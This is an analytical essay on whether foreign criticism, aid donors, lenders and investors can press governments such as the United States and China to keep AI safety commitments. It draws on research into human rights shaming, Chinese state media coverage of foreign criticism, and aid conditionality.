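The oldest international campaign on AI is about weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Human Rights Watch and other organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, and states began discussing these weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014. The Geneva talks require consensus, so any military power can block a treaty. Campaigners and sympathetic states therefore also went to the General Assembly, where in December 2024 166 countries voted for further consultations and three, including Russia, voted against. By the end of 2025 there was no treaty. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and in 2023 its defence department updated a directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons.

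The campaign has been good at getting governments to talk and at recruiting smaller states, but it has not made the leading military powers give up anything they wanted. Unlike campaigns in the boomerang model, it did not begin with a persecuted local group. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes the reverse pattern, in which international organisations meet an obstacle at the international level and look for local partners to help them overcome it. This pattern fits AI campaigns better than the original model does.

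Campaigns over frontier AI are newer and have mostly produced statements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months, but they did not pause. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed a call for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

The campaigners have had more success inside the United States. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a safety bill sponsored by AI safety groups, but he signed a narrower one the following year. The boomerang model fits these campaigners badly because they can lobby lawmakers, go to court and demonstrate outside a developer's offices. Industry groups may outspend them, but nobody has silenced them, so they have less reason to seek help abroad and foreigners have less reason to think they need it. In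 China, where independent campaigning is much riskier, a blocked group would need foreign allies more, but the government could easily portray it as a tool of a rival power.

One campaign came close to a boomerang, although its target was a company. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of more powerful models. They accused Google of breaking a safety commitment that it and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro months before the letter without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. It replied that it was honouring its commitments. With a written promise, a date and a missing document, the campaigners had about as strong a basis for accountability politics as they could expect. But they lacked leverage, because the signatories did not threaten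 to take anything away from Google.

They also had no identifiable victims. Nobody can name a person hurt by a late safety report, and if an untested model later helped someone carry out a cyberattack, the attacker, the developer and the testing institute would all stand between the minister and the harm. Some harms from AI do have identifiable victims. Parents whose teenage children had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots testified to the US Senate in September 2025, and their stories needed no technical explanation. But those stories led naturally to demands for protections for children, not for tests of frontier models.

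### How vulnerable are the leading AI states?

Two of the scope conditions favour critics of the United States and China. Both countries have capable governments, and although the firms that have to comply are private, few of them can build a frontier model. A ministry that wanted to test every such model would deal with a handful of companies rather than thousands of police stations.

The larger obstacle is that the United States and China are not very vulnerable to outside pressure. Other states can do little to hurt either country without hurting themselves, and neither depends very heavily on trade, which amounts to about a quarter of GDP in the United States and somewhat more than a third in China. Both care about their standing, but each also has admirers and partners, and can readily answer criticism by criticizing the other. The climate results suggest that NGO criticism would have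 more effect on smaller, trade-dependent countries that have signed many agreements, but few of those countries have a frontier AI developer.

Activists could still matter by making other audiences more likely to act. They control almost nothing that a government values, so they would have no row of their own in the simple model of the skipped test. But other states had a 0.2 chance of acting and contributed 5.4 units to the expected cost. If activists doubled that chance by supplying evidence and lobbying ministers, the contribution would rise to 10.8. Even if voters heard nothing, the total would be 14.2 instead of 8.8, and the government would run the test. The doubling is an invented figure. The record on autonomous weapons suggests it is much easier to double the number of states willing to vote for a resolution than the number willing to give something up.

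## Governments that control what citizens hear

Activists may persuade more foreign states to protest, but citizens have to hear the criticism before it can lead them to pressure their government. An authoritarian government decides much of what its citizens read, so it can prevent this pressure by keeping the criticism out or by letting it in with a counter-narrative that turns people against the critic.

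These citizens can't vote the government out, but their anger can still pressure it into reform. Gruffydd-Jones (2022) argues in *Hostile Forces* that public outrage over wrongful executions in China drove reforms, after which death penalty convictions fell by 75 per cent between 2002 and 2013.

### Why a censor would publicise criticism

Margaret Roberts's *Censored* (2018) describes two methods of control that don't rely on fear. Friction makes information slow or awkward to get, for example by blocking a website so that readers need special software to open it. Flooding fills the media with the government's version of events, so that other versions are hard to find. Neither method has to work perfectly, because most people won't go to much trouble for political news. Gruffydd-Jones and his assistants interviewed 170 people in an eastern Chinese city in 2016. Three-quarters had come across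 Western criticism of China, but only about 5 per cent of the interviewees said they had got round the country's internet controls to find it. Some may not have wanted to admit doing so, but most said they had seen the criticism in newspapers or on television.

State media carry a good deal of foreign criticism, for several possible reasons. Official news is less believable when it omits a story that many people already know. A government may also want to publicise an arrest as a warning to citizens, and can do so by reporting the foreign protest against it. Above all, criticism that looks like an attack on the nation may lead people to defend the conduct that foreigners are complaining about. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* adds that governments may be trying to mobilise domestic allies or send a signal to foreigners.

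A government that publicizes foreign criticism as an insult risks drawing its citizens' attention to the abuse being criticized. In 1990 Morocco's government ran an advertising campaign at home to denounce a critical report by Amnesty International, and so told the country what was in it. When Chinese state media attacked American comments on the arrest of human rights lawyers in 2015, one popular reply online was that nobody would have known about the arrests otherwise.

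In the simple model of the skipped AI test, a censor controls the chance that citizens hear the criticism. The government would want that chance to be zero if criticism would turn citizens against it, and as high as possible if criticism would make them rally. In the earlier rally example, 40% of the public heard the protest, which took 2.4 units off the expected cost of skipping the test. If state media raised that share to 90%, the rally would take off 5.4 units, lowering the total from 8.8 to 3.4.

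### Which criticism Chinese readers see

In *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) tested whether Chinese censors behave this way. He collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure on China over human rights between 1979 and 2011, including statements, sanctions and meetings with dissidents, and searched for each in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The newspaper reported 228 of them, or 17 per cent.

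Criticism from the United States was more than twice as likely to appear in the Chinese paper as criticism from other Western countries, and criticism from non-Western countries hardly ever appeared. Gruffydd-Jones allowed for whether the *New York Times* had covered each item, so the difference wasn't just because American criticism is bigger news. In the four weeks after a clash between China and the United States, such as NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the Chinese paper reported American criticism more than five times as often as usual. In the four weeks after a Chinese leader or foreign minister visited the United States, it reported little more than a third of the usual amount, although Americans were criticising China slightly more.

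The content of the criticism also mattered. The newspaper was over twice as likely to report general complaints about human rights as complaints about a particular abuse, and almost four times as likely to report complaints about a known policy, such as the one-child rule. Readers would learn little new from general complaints or complaints about known policies. In the week after soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, foreign criticism contained many new facts, and the newspaper was about a sixth as likely to report any given item as at other times.

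Gruffydd-Jones accepts that Chinese newspapers report quarrels with America partly because such stories sell, but points out that they also gave American criticism plenty of space in the 1950s and 1960s, when they had no need to attract readers. They have also publicised criticism that almost nobody had noticed. The *People's Daily* paid little attention to Human Rights Watch's annual reports on China until the Arab uprisings of 2011, when Beijing began to regard such groups as dangerous. It then covered the reports heavily, even though the *New York Times* did not. Censors have also suppressed stories of enormous public interest. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, for example, state media reported the World Health Organization's praise of China but left out its criticism.

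### How the criticism affects them

None of this shows that the criticism helps the government. To test this, Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in early 2016 about women's rights, a subject they could discuss fairly safely. Some first read a two-sentence report that an American spokeswoman had criticised China's record, others read the same words attributed to an African Union spokeswoman, and a control group read neither. People who read the American criticism were 6.6 percentage points less likely than the control group to say that women's rights in China were not good enough, and 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition. The African Union's criticism had no effect.

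A second experiment, with 1,211 people in 2018, used a realistic news story about the authorities closing a women's rights centre. Of those who read only about the closure, 67.5 per cent were willing to "like" a social media post calling for the centre to reopen. When the story led with American demands to reopen it, that share was 9.5 percentage points lower, and willingness to choose a women's group for a donation was 12.4 points lower. The effect was larger if the centre had "Tibet" in its name.

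The criticism that state media publicise is broadly the kind that worked against the critics' cause in these experiments.

| Criticism | Coverage in the *People's Daily* | Effect in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States | More than twice as likely as from other Western countries | Less concern about women's rights |
| From non-Western sources | Almost none | No change (African Union) |
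| About Tibet and other regions with separatist histories | Nearly twice as likely as on other subjects | Larger fall in support for activists (Tibet) |
| Aimed only at China's leaders | Off limits, according to local journalists | No fall in concern |

Fear probably doesn't explain the fall in support for the activist group after American criticism, because most respondents sided with the group when the story didn't mention America, and American criticism did not make them more likely to refuse to answer. The fall was larger among patriotic people and among those who distrusted Washington's policy towards China. It was also larger among liberal, educated city-dwellers, the people activists would most hope to recruit.

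Outside an experiment, people encounter such criticism among hundreds of other stories. In July 2011 President Obama met the Dalai Lama at short notice, while a survey company happened to be interviewing people across China. State media attacked the meeting on their front pages. Gruffydd-Jones compared the answers of 1,539 people interviewed in the five days before and after the news. On a scale from 1 to 10, those interviewed before rated how democratic China was at 6.64 on average, and those interviewed after rated it at 7.2. The effect disappeared within about five days, though a deadly train crash near Wenzhou on 23 July, which angered many Chinese, may have shortened it. A boost this short would help a government through a brief crisis, but it would have to be repeated to do more.

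### Which counter-narratives work

Chinese officials usually answer foreign criticism by saying that outsiders are interfering in China's affairs, are hypocrites, or want to hold back a rising country. Gruffydd-Jones tested two of these replies by adding one or the other to the story about the women's centre. When the government accused the United States of using human rights to threaten China's stability, willingness to like the activists' post fell by a further 8.2 points. When it only told the United States not to interfere, willingness rose. The interference reply may be weaker because it doesn't explain what China would lose by reopening the centre.

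The charge of hypocrisy is popular, and many interviewees brought up American racism. But they also called the African Union hypocritical, without becoming nearly as defensive about China, so hypocrisy probably isn't what makes American criticism backfire. The charge may even help the critics' cause, because a government that condemns an abuse abroad also reminds its own citizens of the standard. PoliSciData's *U.S. Rights Abuses Strengthen Support for Minority Rights in China* summarises a study in which publicity about racial discrimination in America made Chinese citizens more supportive of minority rights.

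In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two survey experiments in China on official rhetoric in territorial disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. They also thought better of a restrained government if it reminded them of past foreign injustice or said that patience now would bring success later. Invoking national humiliation can therefore help a government either stand firm or back down.

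Backing down may still be harder once a government has stirred up its public. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that nationalist protests are risky to allow and damaging to repress, so a government that permits them shows foreigners that it has little room to compromise. Censorship leaves a government more room to compromise. In 2015 Chinese police detained five feminists who had planned to hand out leaflets about sexual harassment. State media barely mentioned the case, and the women were out on bail after about five weeks of foreign protest. Gruffydd-Jones also looked at 1,199 Chinese political prisoners who were eventually freed, and found that those whose arrests the *People's Daily* had reported were about half as likely as the others to have got bail instead of a trial. He warns that this isn't a rigorous test, and the newspaper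 may have reported the cases in which the government had already decided to be harsh.

Democracies also use counter-narratives, as the defiant American replies in Tingley and Tomz's experiments imply. In February 2021, after the singer Rihanna drew attention to protests by Indian farmers, India's foreign ministry accused "vested interest groups" of exploiting them. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist who studies shaming, suggests in CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective* that elected leaders may be especially prone to defiance because they depend more on an indignant public. She adds that a leader who expects such indignation can deliberately provoke foreign criticism. But a democratic government can't choose which criticism its citizens hear. Indian farmers kept protesting against the government's farm laws, newspapers kept covering the protests, and the government repealed the laws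 that November.

### Criticism that gets through

Most Chinese interviewees thought foreign criticism of their country's air pollution was justified, even when it came from the United States. In 2012 the *Global Times*, a nationalist state-owned newspaper, told the American embassy to stop publishing its hourly measurements of Beijing's air and accused it of trying to stir up the public. Readers mostly sided with the embassy, and one asked the paper, "Do you think people are blind?" They could see the pollution and were breathing it, so they could check the criticism for themselves.

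Criticism also did less harm to the activists' cause when it explicitly blamed China's leaders and not its people. In the 2016 experiment, this distinction removed the effect of American criticism. Respondents who had also seen a small Chinese flag on the screen became 5.7 points more likely than the control group to say that women's rights were not good enough. News of an abuse without a foreign demand seemed to raise concern slightly.

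The source of criticism matters outside China too. Terman argues in Public Seminar that governments find criticism from allies more credible and want to protect the relationship, whereas criticism from rivals often provokes defiance. But states criticise their rivals more readily than their allies, so the most common kind of shaming is the least likely to work.

Hendrix and Wong found in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty* that autocracies respond more to shaming than democracies do, which seems to contradict all this. They attribute the difference to the information that foreign critics supply, but if Gruffydd-Jones is right, Chinese censors keep most of that information out and publicise mainly the criticism that helps the government. Shaming might still influence an autocracy's leaders directly, since they read the foreign press and care how other governments treat them. Some autocracies may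 also be worse at censorship than China.

ChinaFile's *China's Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* makes a more direct case for persistence. It argues that the Communist Party justifies ruling without free elections by claiming that the people are content, which makes it sensitive to evidence that they aren't. That gives the Party good reason to fear such evidence, but also a reason to censor it.

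### Distillation and the story of a country held back

A Chinese counter-narrative about AI could draw on attitudes the public already holds. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a 2026 study from Hong Kong, examined social media discussion of a domestic hardware company under sanctions, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one. Its abstract names neither the country nor the products, though the description fits China. Stories of victimhood that began with the sanctions carried over into how people judged the foreign AI system, while they discussed the domestic one in terms of breakthroughs and national pride. In a survey experiment, messages about a technological threat to the nation also made people feel less positive about the foreign system. The study suggests that a complaint about a Chinese model would reach people who already connect AI with foreign attempts to hold their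 country back, though it covers opinions of products and doesn't show how people would react to foreign criticism of their government.

A dispute over distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, shows how easily such a complaint fits that story. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in private talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

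That defence challenges the rule but not the facts. It has some force because distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Critics had no international pledge on the subject that they could accuse China of breaking. The accusation also had most of the features Gruffydd-Jones found in criticism that state media tend to publicise. It came from a rival's security agencies at a tense time, and it concerned competition between the two countries rather than harm to anyone in China. American limits on chip sales to China make it easy to present the accusation as another attempt at containment.

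If Washington complained that Beijing had let a developer release an untested model, many Chinese readers might dismiss the complaint as another attempt to contain China, even if it was correct. They would find a similar complaint from Singapore or Brazil harder to dismiss, but Chinese newspapers would be less likely to print it.

Criticism would be most persuasive if an untested model had already hurt people in China, for instance by helping criminals empty victims' bank accounts. Such a case would resemble the 2008 scandal in which contaminated milk powder reportedly made about 300,000 Chinese infants ill. State media ignored foreign criticism of the scandal, but parents knew their children were sick. Victims of an AI-assisted fraud would know they had lost money, but might never learn that a model was involved or that the government had promised to test it.

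### Who else inside the country could object

Chinese citizens might well disapprove if they learned that their government had broken a promise about AI. In experiments on 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that people disapproved when their government failed to carry out its threats and commitments, because they worried about China's reputation. But state newspapers are unlikely to report that the government has broken a promise.

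Officials are harder to keep uninformed than citizens. Xinhua, the state news agency, has long prepared confidential reports for senior officials that include foreign news the public doesn't see. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that political elites in many autocracies can punish a leader much as voters do, provided they can coordinate and the leader can't easily remove them first. Neither condition seems well met in China, where Xi Jinping has abolished presidential term limits and purged many senior officials. Party elites would also need a reason to object. They might welcome a skipped test that let China launch sooner, but might object to one that led to an accident or lost the country access to foreign technology.

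Technical advisers can't remove leaders from office, but they may influence what those leaders regard as dangerous. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, joined Western researchers in calling for red lines that AI development should not cross. That July the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. An adviser who objected to a skipped safety test could now quote the Party's own policy, though the timing doesn't prove that Yao and his colleagues brought that policy about.

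Chinese AI companies have models that the government wants. Some also want foreign customers, who may be wary of an untested product. However, the firm that asked to skip the test would be on the government's side, and its competitors would take a risk by complaining. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they had halted the stock market launch of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest launch in history.

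Foreign critics may reach these insiders more effectively in private. An adviser can pass on a private technical warning from a foreign laboratory as useful information about a dangerous model. If Washington has already issued the same warning publicly, an adviser who repeats it risks appearing to speak for the United States.

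## Aid donors and international lenders

A government that censors its own newspapers can't stop foreign aid officials from reading criticism of it. If the country is poor, those officials control money its government needs. This aid is bilateral when it comes from a single donor government and multilateral when it comes through an institution that many governments own, such as the World Bank.

### Why donors punish some governments and spare others

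Donor governments answer to their own voters. In a 2011 Eurobarometer survey of more than 25,000 people in 27 countries, over 90 per cent said aid should depend on democracy, human rights and good governance. Few voters follow events in recipient countries, but officials may act on what they expect voters to think. Dietrich and Murdie's *Human rights shaming through INGOs and foreign aid delivery* (2017) cites a senior Swedish official who said the ministry considers changing its dealings with a partner country when abuses there make headlines. The official added that the ministry feels direct pressure to act when campaign groups criticise a dictator in the national newspaper.

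Donors may also care about the norm itself. In *The flag and the stick*, Dasandi and Erez (2023) distinguish two purposes of threatening to suspend aid. The "stick" is the attempt to change what the recipient does, while the "flag" is a public show of commitment to a norm, meant for other states as well as voters at home. A donor might therefore cut aid even if it expects the recipient to carry on as before.

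Donors weigh criticism of a recipient against what they get for their money, such as military cooperation, UN votes or a friendly ruler in a dangerous region. Dietrich and Murdie give the example of Egypt in 2013, where violent repression of protests led a majority of Americans to favour sanctions, but the US government made no significant change to its aid policy.

Nielsen's *Rewarding Human Rights?* (2013) estimated how much such ties matter, using aid from 17 rich donors to 118 developing countries between 1981 and 2004. Donors cut economic aid, such as money for infrastructure and government budgets, by about 6 per cent on average when a country's human rights violations rose by one point on an eight-point scale. They didn't clearly cut aid for basic social services, which goes to the poorest citizens. The table shows how economic aid changed after the same rise, depending on the recipient's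 ties to the donor.

| Recipient's tie to the donor | Change in economic aid |
|---|---|
| Votes with the donor on nearly every UN vote | +9% |
| Votes with the donor about half the time | −6% |
| Votes against the donor nearly every time | −22% |
| Has a military alliance with the donor | Slight increase |
| Has no alliance with the donor | About −7% |

Allies may get more aid because governments often turn to repression when they are in trouble, and a friendly donor wants them to survive. Donors' commitment to human rights seems to explain little, since donors that had ratified more human rights treaties were no quicker to cut aid.

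Nielsen measured how donors respond to abuse rather than to criticism of it, but his figures on press coverage come closer to showing the effect of criticism. Recipients lost more than 15 per cent of their economic aid when the *New York Times* covered their violations very heavily, and about 6 per cent when it did not cover them. These figures suggest that publicity more than doubles the loss of aid, but the difference was not statistically significant in many of Nielsen's alternative analyses.

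### Political cover from an international body

The World Bank's founding articles forbid its officials to let a borrower's political character influence their decisions. But Lebovic and Voeten (2009) argue in *The Cost of Shame* that the Bank could punish governments that individual governments lack the incentive to punish, provided somebody else condemned them first.

The UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of member states that the Human Rights Council replaced in 2006, could pass resolutions explicitly criticising a government's record. Lebovic and Voeten argue that such a resolution informed lenders about abuses and gave them political cover, because they could present a refusal to lend as a response to the judgement of many states rather than as their own political opinion.

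Their statistics fit the argument. After the Commission condemned a country, multilateral aid to it fell sizeably, especially aid from the World Bank. Total aid from individual donor governments didn't change. Human rights conditions, as captured by general measures, had no separate effect on multilateral aid, so multilateral lenders could treat two governments with equally bad records quite differently if the Commission condemned only one of them. Bank officials could have learned about torture from Amnesty International's reports, which suggests that they needed the political cover of a condemnation more than the information in it.

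A condemned country may also have already lost the support of powerful states, which then turned both the Commission and the Bank against it. Nielsen describes the study partly in these terms, as showing that powerful states press multilateral agencies to impose penalties they won't impose themselves. The resolution would then be more a sign of the country's isolation than the cause of its loss of funding.

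Countries aligned with a powerful state may avoid condemnation in the first place. According to *When the targets are members and donors* (2019), countries that voted with the United States in the General Assembly tended to get more favourable reviews from the UN's Committee against Torture. Its members are independent experts, so a body made up of governments is unlikely to be fairer.

Bilateral aid may show no overall change because donors react in opposite ways that cancel out. Esarey and DeMeritt (2017), in *Political Context and the Consequences of Naming and Shaming for Human Rights Abuse*, found that after UN condemnation, countries that had been receiving little bilateral aid got less, while countries that had been receiving a lot got as much as before or more. They treat the size of earlier aid as a measure of what the donor gains from the relationship, because a recipient with more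 to offer can bargain for more. This measure is rough, since extreme poverty can also lead donors to give a country a lot of aid.

Esarey and DeMeritt found no fall in total bilateral aid after criticism by human rights organisations. In *Shaming a country for human rights abuse can have varying results* (2016), a university press release, they speculate that the UN's criticism matters more because several states produce it through an explicit political process. This resembles Lebovic and Voeten's idea of cover.

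*Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports that the more aid a state received from the United States, the more likely it was to give in when the United States threatened it with sanctions. Donors therefore have the most power over their largest recipients, but those are the governments they are least inclined to threaten.

### Sending aid around the government

Donors can also express disapproval by sending aid through charities, international organisations and other bodies outside the recipient country's government. Dietrich and Murdie studied this practice, which they call bypass, in 23 donor countries between 2004 and 2010. They counted how often human rights organisations had criticised each recipient government in Reuters news reports, then looked at how donors delivered aid the following year. On average, 56 per cent of a donor's aid to a country bypassed its government. The share was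 60 per cent after one criticism and 63 per cent after three.

Dietrich and Murdie expected small donors such as Sweden to react more than the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, which have more strategic interests to protect. The increase in rerouted aid was statistically significant among the smaller donors but not among the five major ones. However, they found no significant difference when they compared the two groups directly. The major donors' reactions varied so much that they may have rerouted just as much aid on average.

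Later research on condemnation by the UN's human rights bodies found a similar pattern. Donors sent more aid through local and international charities, particularly when the media covered the condemnation, but didn't cut their aid to the government.

A ruler can lose when donors send aid through charities instead of ministries. Money that passes through ministries pays officials, rewards loyal districts and lets the president take credit for new clinics. A charity chooses its own staff and where to work, and may well hire the president's critics. Some indirect evidence comes from Uganda. *Elite and Mass Support for Foreign Aid Versus Government Programs* reports an experiment that described real development projects to members of parliament and citizens, and randomly varied who was said to be paying. The politicians preferred government programmes to foreign aid. Ugandan citizens have tended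 to prefer donor-funded projects, and in another survey most wanted donors to give money to charities rather than district governments.

Governments probably lose little, though. Suppose a country receives $100 million in aid, of which $44 million goes to its government. If the government's share falls from 44 to 40 per cent and total aid stays the same, it loses $4 million. But the share could also fall to 40 per cent because charities get an extra $10 million. The government would then still receive $44 million and would only miss out on the increase. Dietrich and Murdie's results look more like the second case, because they found that bypass aid rose with no systematic change in the amount going to governments.

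### When citizens support the criticised conduct

Dasandi and Erez object that threats to cut aid rest on the often false assumption that most citizens oppose what their government is doing. If most citizens support it, the government can present the threat as foreign bullying and become more popular by resisting.

A Ugandan bill of 2009 prescribed the death penalty for some homosexual acts. The United States, Britain, Sweden and the EU threatened to suspend aid. President Yoweri Museveni at first called the bill "fascist" and acknowledged that Western pressure was one reason he opposed it. But 96 per cent of Ugandans surveyed in 2007 had said that society should not accept homosexuality. The bill's supporters publicised the donors' threats, people demonstrated against foreign interference, and members of parliament worried that they would lose their seats if they voted no. Parliament passed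 the bill in December 2013 and Museveni signed it two months later. Uganda's Constitutional Court annulled the law in August 2014 because too few members had been present for the vote. Bush notes in *On Local Backlash to Foreign Human Rights Pressure* that Sweden had already resumed its aid by then.

The threats were not solely responsible for the law. Public opinion was hostile to gay people long before donors spoke, and Dasandi and Erez mention the influence of American evangelists and of Ugandan tabloids that published the names of people they suspected were gay. Still, the threats gave the bill's supporters an argument about sovereignty that they would otherwise have lacked. Private threats might have avoided this, but a recipient may not believe a threat that the donor can drop without embarrassment, and nobody else would see the donor's disapproval.

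Uganda passed a similar anti-LGBT law in 2023, again with the death penalty for some acts. That August the World Bank (2023) said that the law contradicted its values and that it would not present any new public financing for Uganda to its board until it had tested extra measures to protect sexual minorities in the projects it funded. It tied the suspension to its own environmental and social standards. Reuters' *World Bank to resume Uganda funding after halt over anti-LGBT law* (2025) reports that the Bank declared these measures satisfactory in June 2025 and that its board had approved three new projects, although the law was still in force.

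Pulse Uganda's *World Bank ends loan freeze to Uganda* (2025) reports that the freeze significantly disrupted funding for development projects, though Museveni had repeatedly dismissed its effect. The World Bank is one of Uganda's largest sources of outside finance, so nearly two years without new loans must have hurt. But the Bank's condition applied to its own projects, and Uganda could meet it without repealing any law.

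### Public loans and AI

Aid donors and international lenders can't put financial pressure on the governments that matter most for frontier AI. The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder, and China is one of the world's biggest lenders to developing countries. If either government skipped a promised safety test, no donor could punish it by withholding money it needed. The United Arab Emirates, which is building some of the largest data centres outside those two countries, is also rich enough to lend.

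Some countries that do borrow play a smaller part in AI. India has a growing AI industry and borrows a few billion dollars a year from the World Bank, but these loans equal only about a thousandth of its GDP. Kenya depends more on such loans, and in 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a $1 billion data centre project there. Pakistan announced in 2025, while relying on a loan of about $7 billion from the International Monetary Fund, that it would reserve 2,000 megawatts of electricity for Bitcoin mining and AI data centres.

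Foreign critics might accuse a country like these of letting a developer train or run a model there to avoid tests it would face at home. Suppose, using invented figures, that hosting the developer is worth 10 units to the government and losing its loans would cost 40. If there is a 5 per cent chance that lenders would suspend the loans, the expected cost is only 2 units. If condemnation by an international body made suspension easier for lenders to justify politically and raised the chance to 30 per cent, the expected cost would be 12, and the government would do better to refuse the developer.

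No UN body currently provides that cover. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but asked it for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which rules out condemning a particular country. The World Bank would also find it hard to punish a borrower for excusing an American developer from a test, because the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, doesn't require such tests either.

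No development bank appears to have made a loan depend on how a government handles frontier AI. The World Bank's environmental and social standards cover matters such as working conditions, pollution and the resettlement of local people. A Pakistani official told senators in July 2025 that the IMF had objected to cheap electricity for crypto mining in Pakistan, but this was a dispute about subsidies. A lender could copy the Ugandan arrangement and attach AI conditions to projects it pays for. In 2025 the World Bank's private-sector arm committed $100 million to Raxio, which builds data centres in Africa. It could ask such a borrower to report any customer that trains a very large model. But a developer that disliked the condition could rent computers elsewhere, since private investors pay for most data centres.

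Governments that have attached AI conditions to public money have mostly had aims other than safety. The EU's research programme comes nearest to a safety condition by requiring applicants to answer ethics questions about any AI in their projects, but this applies to researchers, not governments. An American executive order of July 2025 offers public loans and guarantees to help foreign buyers acquire packages of American chips, models and software. The packages must include cybersecurity measures, but the main purpose is to get other countries to use American technology. Another order, in December 2025, told officials to withhold some federal broadband funds from American states whose AI laws they judged too burdensome.

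A poor country that did face a Western condition on AI might also be able to borrow from China, which offers development finance without demands about human rights or democracy, though often at higher interest rates. The poor country's government could tell its citizens that rich countries wanted to keep AI for themselves, and many might believe it, particularly if the disputed data centre had brought jobs or a better electricity supply.

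## Private investors and credit markets

Private investors fund most frontier AI, while development banks fund very little. Private investors also buy the bonds of governments that aid donors cannot pressure. Foreign criticism could impose costs on even a rich country, without any other government acting, if it led these investors to move their money elsewhere or demand higher interest.

Investors might react to such criticism for two reasons, which predict different behaviour. They might worry about their own reputations. A clothing company with a factory under a brutal regime, for example, may face protests outside its shops. They might also treat the criticism as a sign of risk, since a government criticised from abroad may soon face sanctions or unrest.

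| | Fear for the investor's own name | News about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loud criticism of abuses everyone knows about | Investors may leave | Investors stay |
| A quiet warning from a well-informed source | Investors stay | Investors may leave |
| Who reacts most | Companies with famous brands | Anyone who could lose money, including anonymous bondholders |
| Criticised conduct that raises profits | Still embarrassing | A reason to invest more |

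### Investment and trade after human rights criticism

Most of the evidence concerns foreign direct investment, in which a company buys or builds a business abroad and keeps a lasting stake in it. Using data from 1994 to 2004, Barry, Clay and Flynn found in *Avoiding the Spotlight* (2013) that developing countries tended to receive less of this investment when human rights organisations criticised them. They attribute this to companies' concern for their reputations.

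*Human Rights Shaming and FDI* (Vadlamannati, Janz and Berntsen, 2018) examines criticism by governments, using data on 165 countries from 1977 to 2013. The UN Commission on Human Rights and the Council that replaced it condemned 38 countries in public resolutions during those years. The paper reports that a country received about 49 per cent less foreign direct investment the year after a resolution, but this figure is probably too high. It also reports a fall of 145 per cent for countries with the heaviest press coverage, which suggests that Vadlamannati and colleagues read logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages. If so, the coefficient of −0.49 means a fall of about 39 per cent (1 − e^−0.49), which is still very large.

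Milder UN steps, such as a critical statement by the Commission's chair, had no clear effect. Criticism by human rights organisations had no clear effect either. This conflicts with Barry and colleagues' result, though the two studies covered different countries and years.

Vadlamannati and colleagues suggest that a resolution can mark a government as an outcast whose friends could not protect it, which leads investors to expect worse to come. It can also mark the government as one of the worst abusers, which makes any connection with it embarrassing. Their results on press coverage favour the second explanation. A resolution had no detectable effect on a country whose abuses the *New York Times* had ignored, and a clear effect only when the newspaper had published more than about 20 reports in a year, which was rare. If investors were worried only about diplomatic isolation, they would have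 reason to stay away whether or not American newspapers covered the abuses. But the press may also cover the worst abuses most heavily, and those could frighten investors by themselves.

Both motives seem to have influenced companies in Myanmar. Levi Strauss pulled out in 1992, a few months after the Commission criticised the military government, and said it couldn't do business there without directly supporting the regime. Liz Claiborne, Macy's and the oil company Texaco left later. Unocal, a Californian energy company, stayed despite hostile articles in the *New York Times*. In 1997 the United States banned new American investment in Myanmar, so any investor who had taken the criticism as a warning of sanctions was right.

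Trade follows a similar pattern. *Human Rights, NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States* (Peterson, Murdie and Asal, 2016) found that between 1990 and 2008 abuse alone did not damage a country's exports. The damage grew as human rights organisations publicised the abuse more, but there was none when the importing country was similarly abusive. Buyers seem to have been avoiding embarrassment at home rather than interrupted supplies, which would have worried buyers in abusive countries too. A country that exports untested AI models might likewise lose few sales in places where governments don't test models either.

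A human rights treaty can give investors who fear embarrassment an excuse to invest in a country even if its abuses continue. Garriga (2016), in *Human Rights Regimes, Reputation, and Foreign Direct Investment*, studied 135 developing countries from 1982 to 2011. Garriga reports in openDemocracy's *Are human rights treaties a “reputational umbrella” for foreign investment?* that each additional human rights treaty was associated with more foreign investment, and that the increase was over 250 per cent larger for the worst abusers than for other countries. Abuse deterred investors only if the country had joined three or fewer treaties. A vague AI pledge could give the same cover to a company that wanted to build a data centre in a country with lax oversight. Critics could still accuse the government of breaking the pledge, but investors could cite the pledge to defend their decision.

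### A list that banks take seriously

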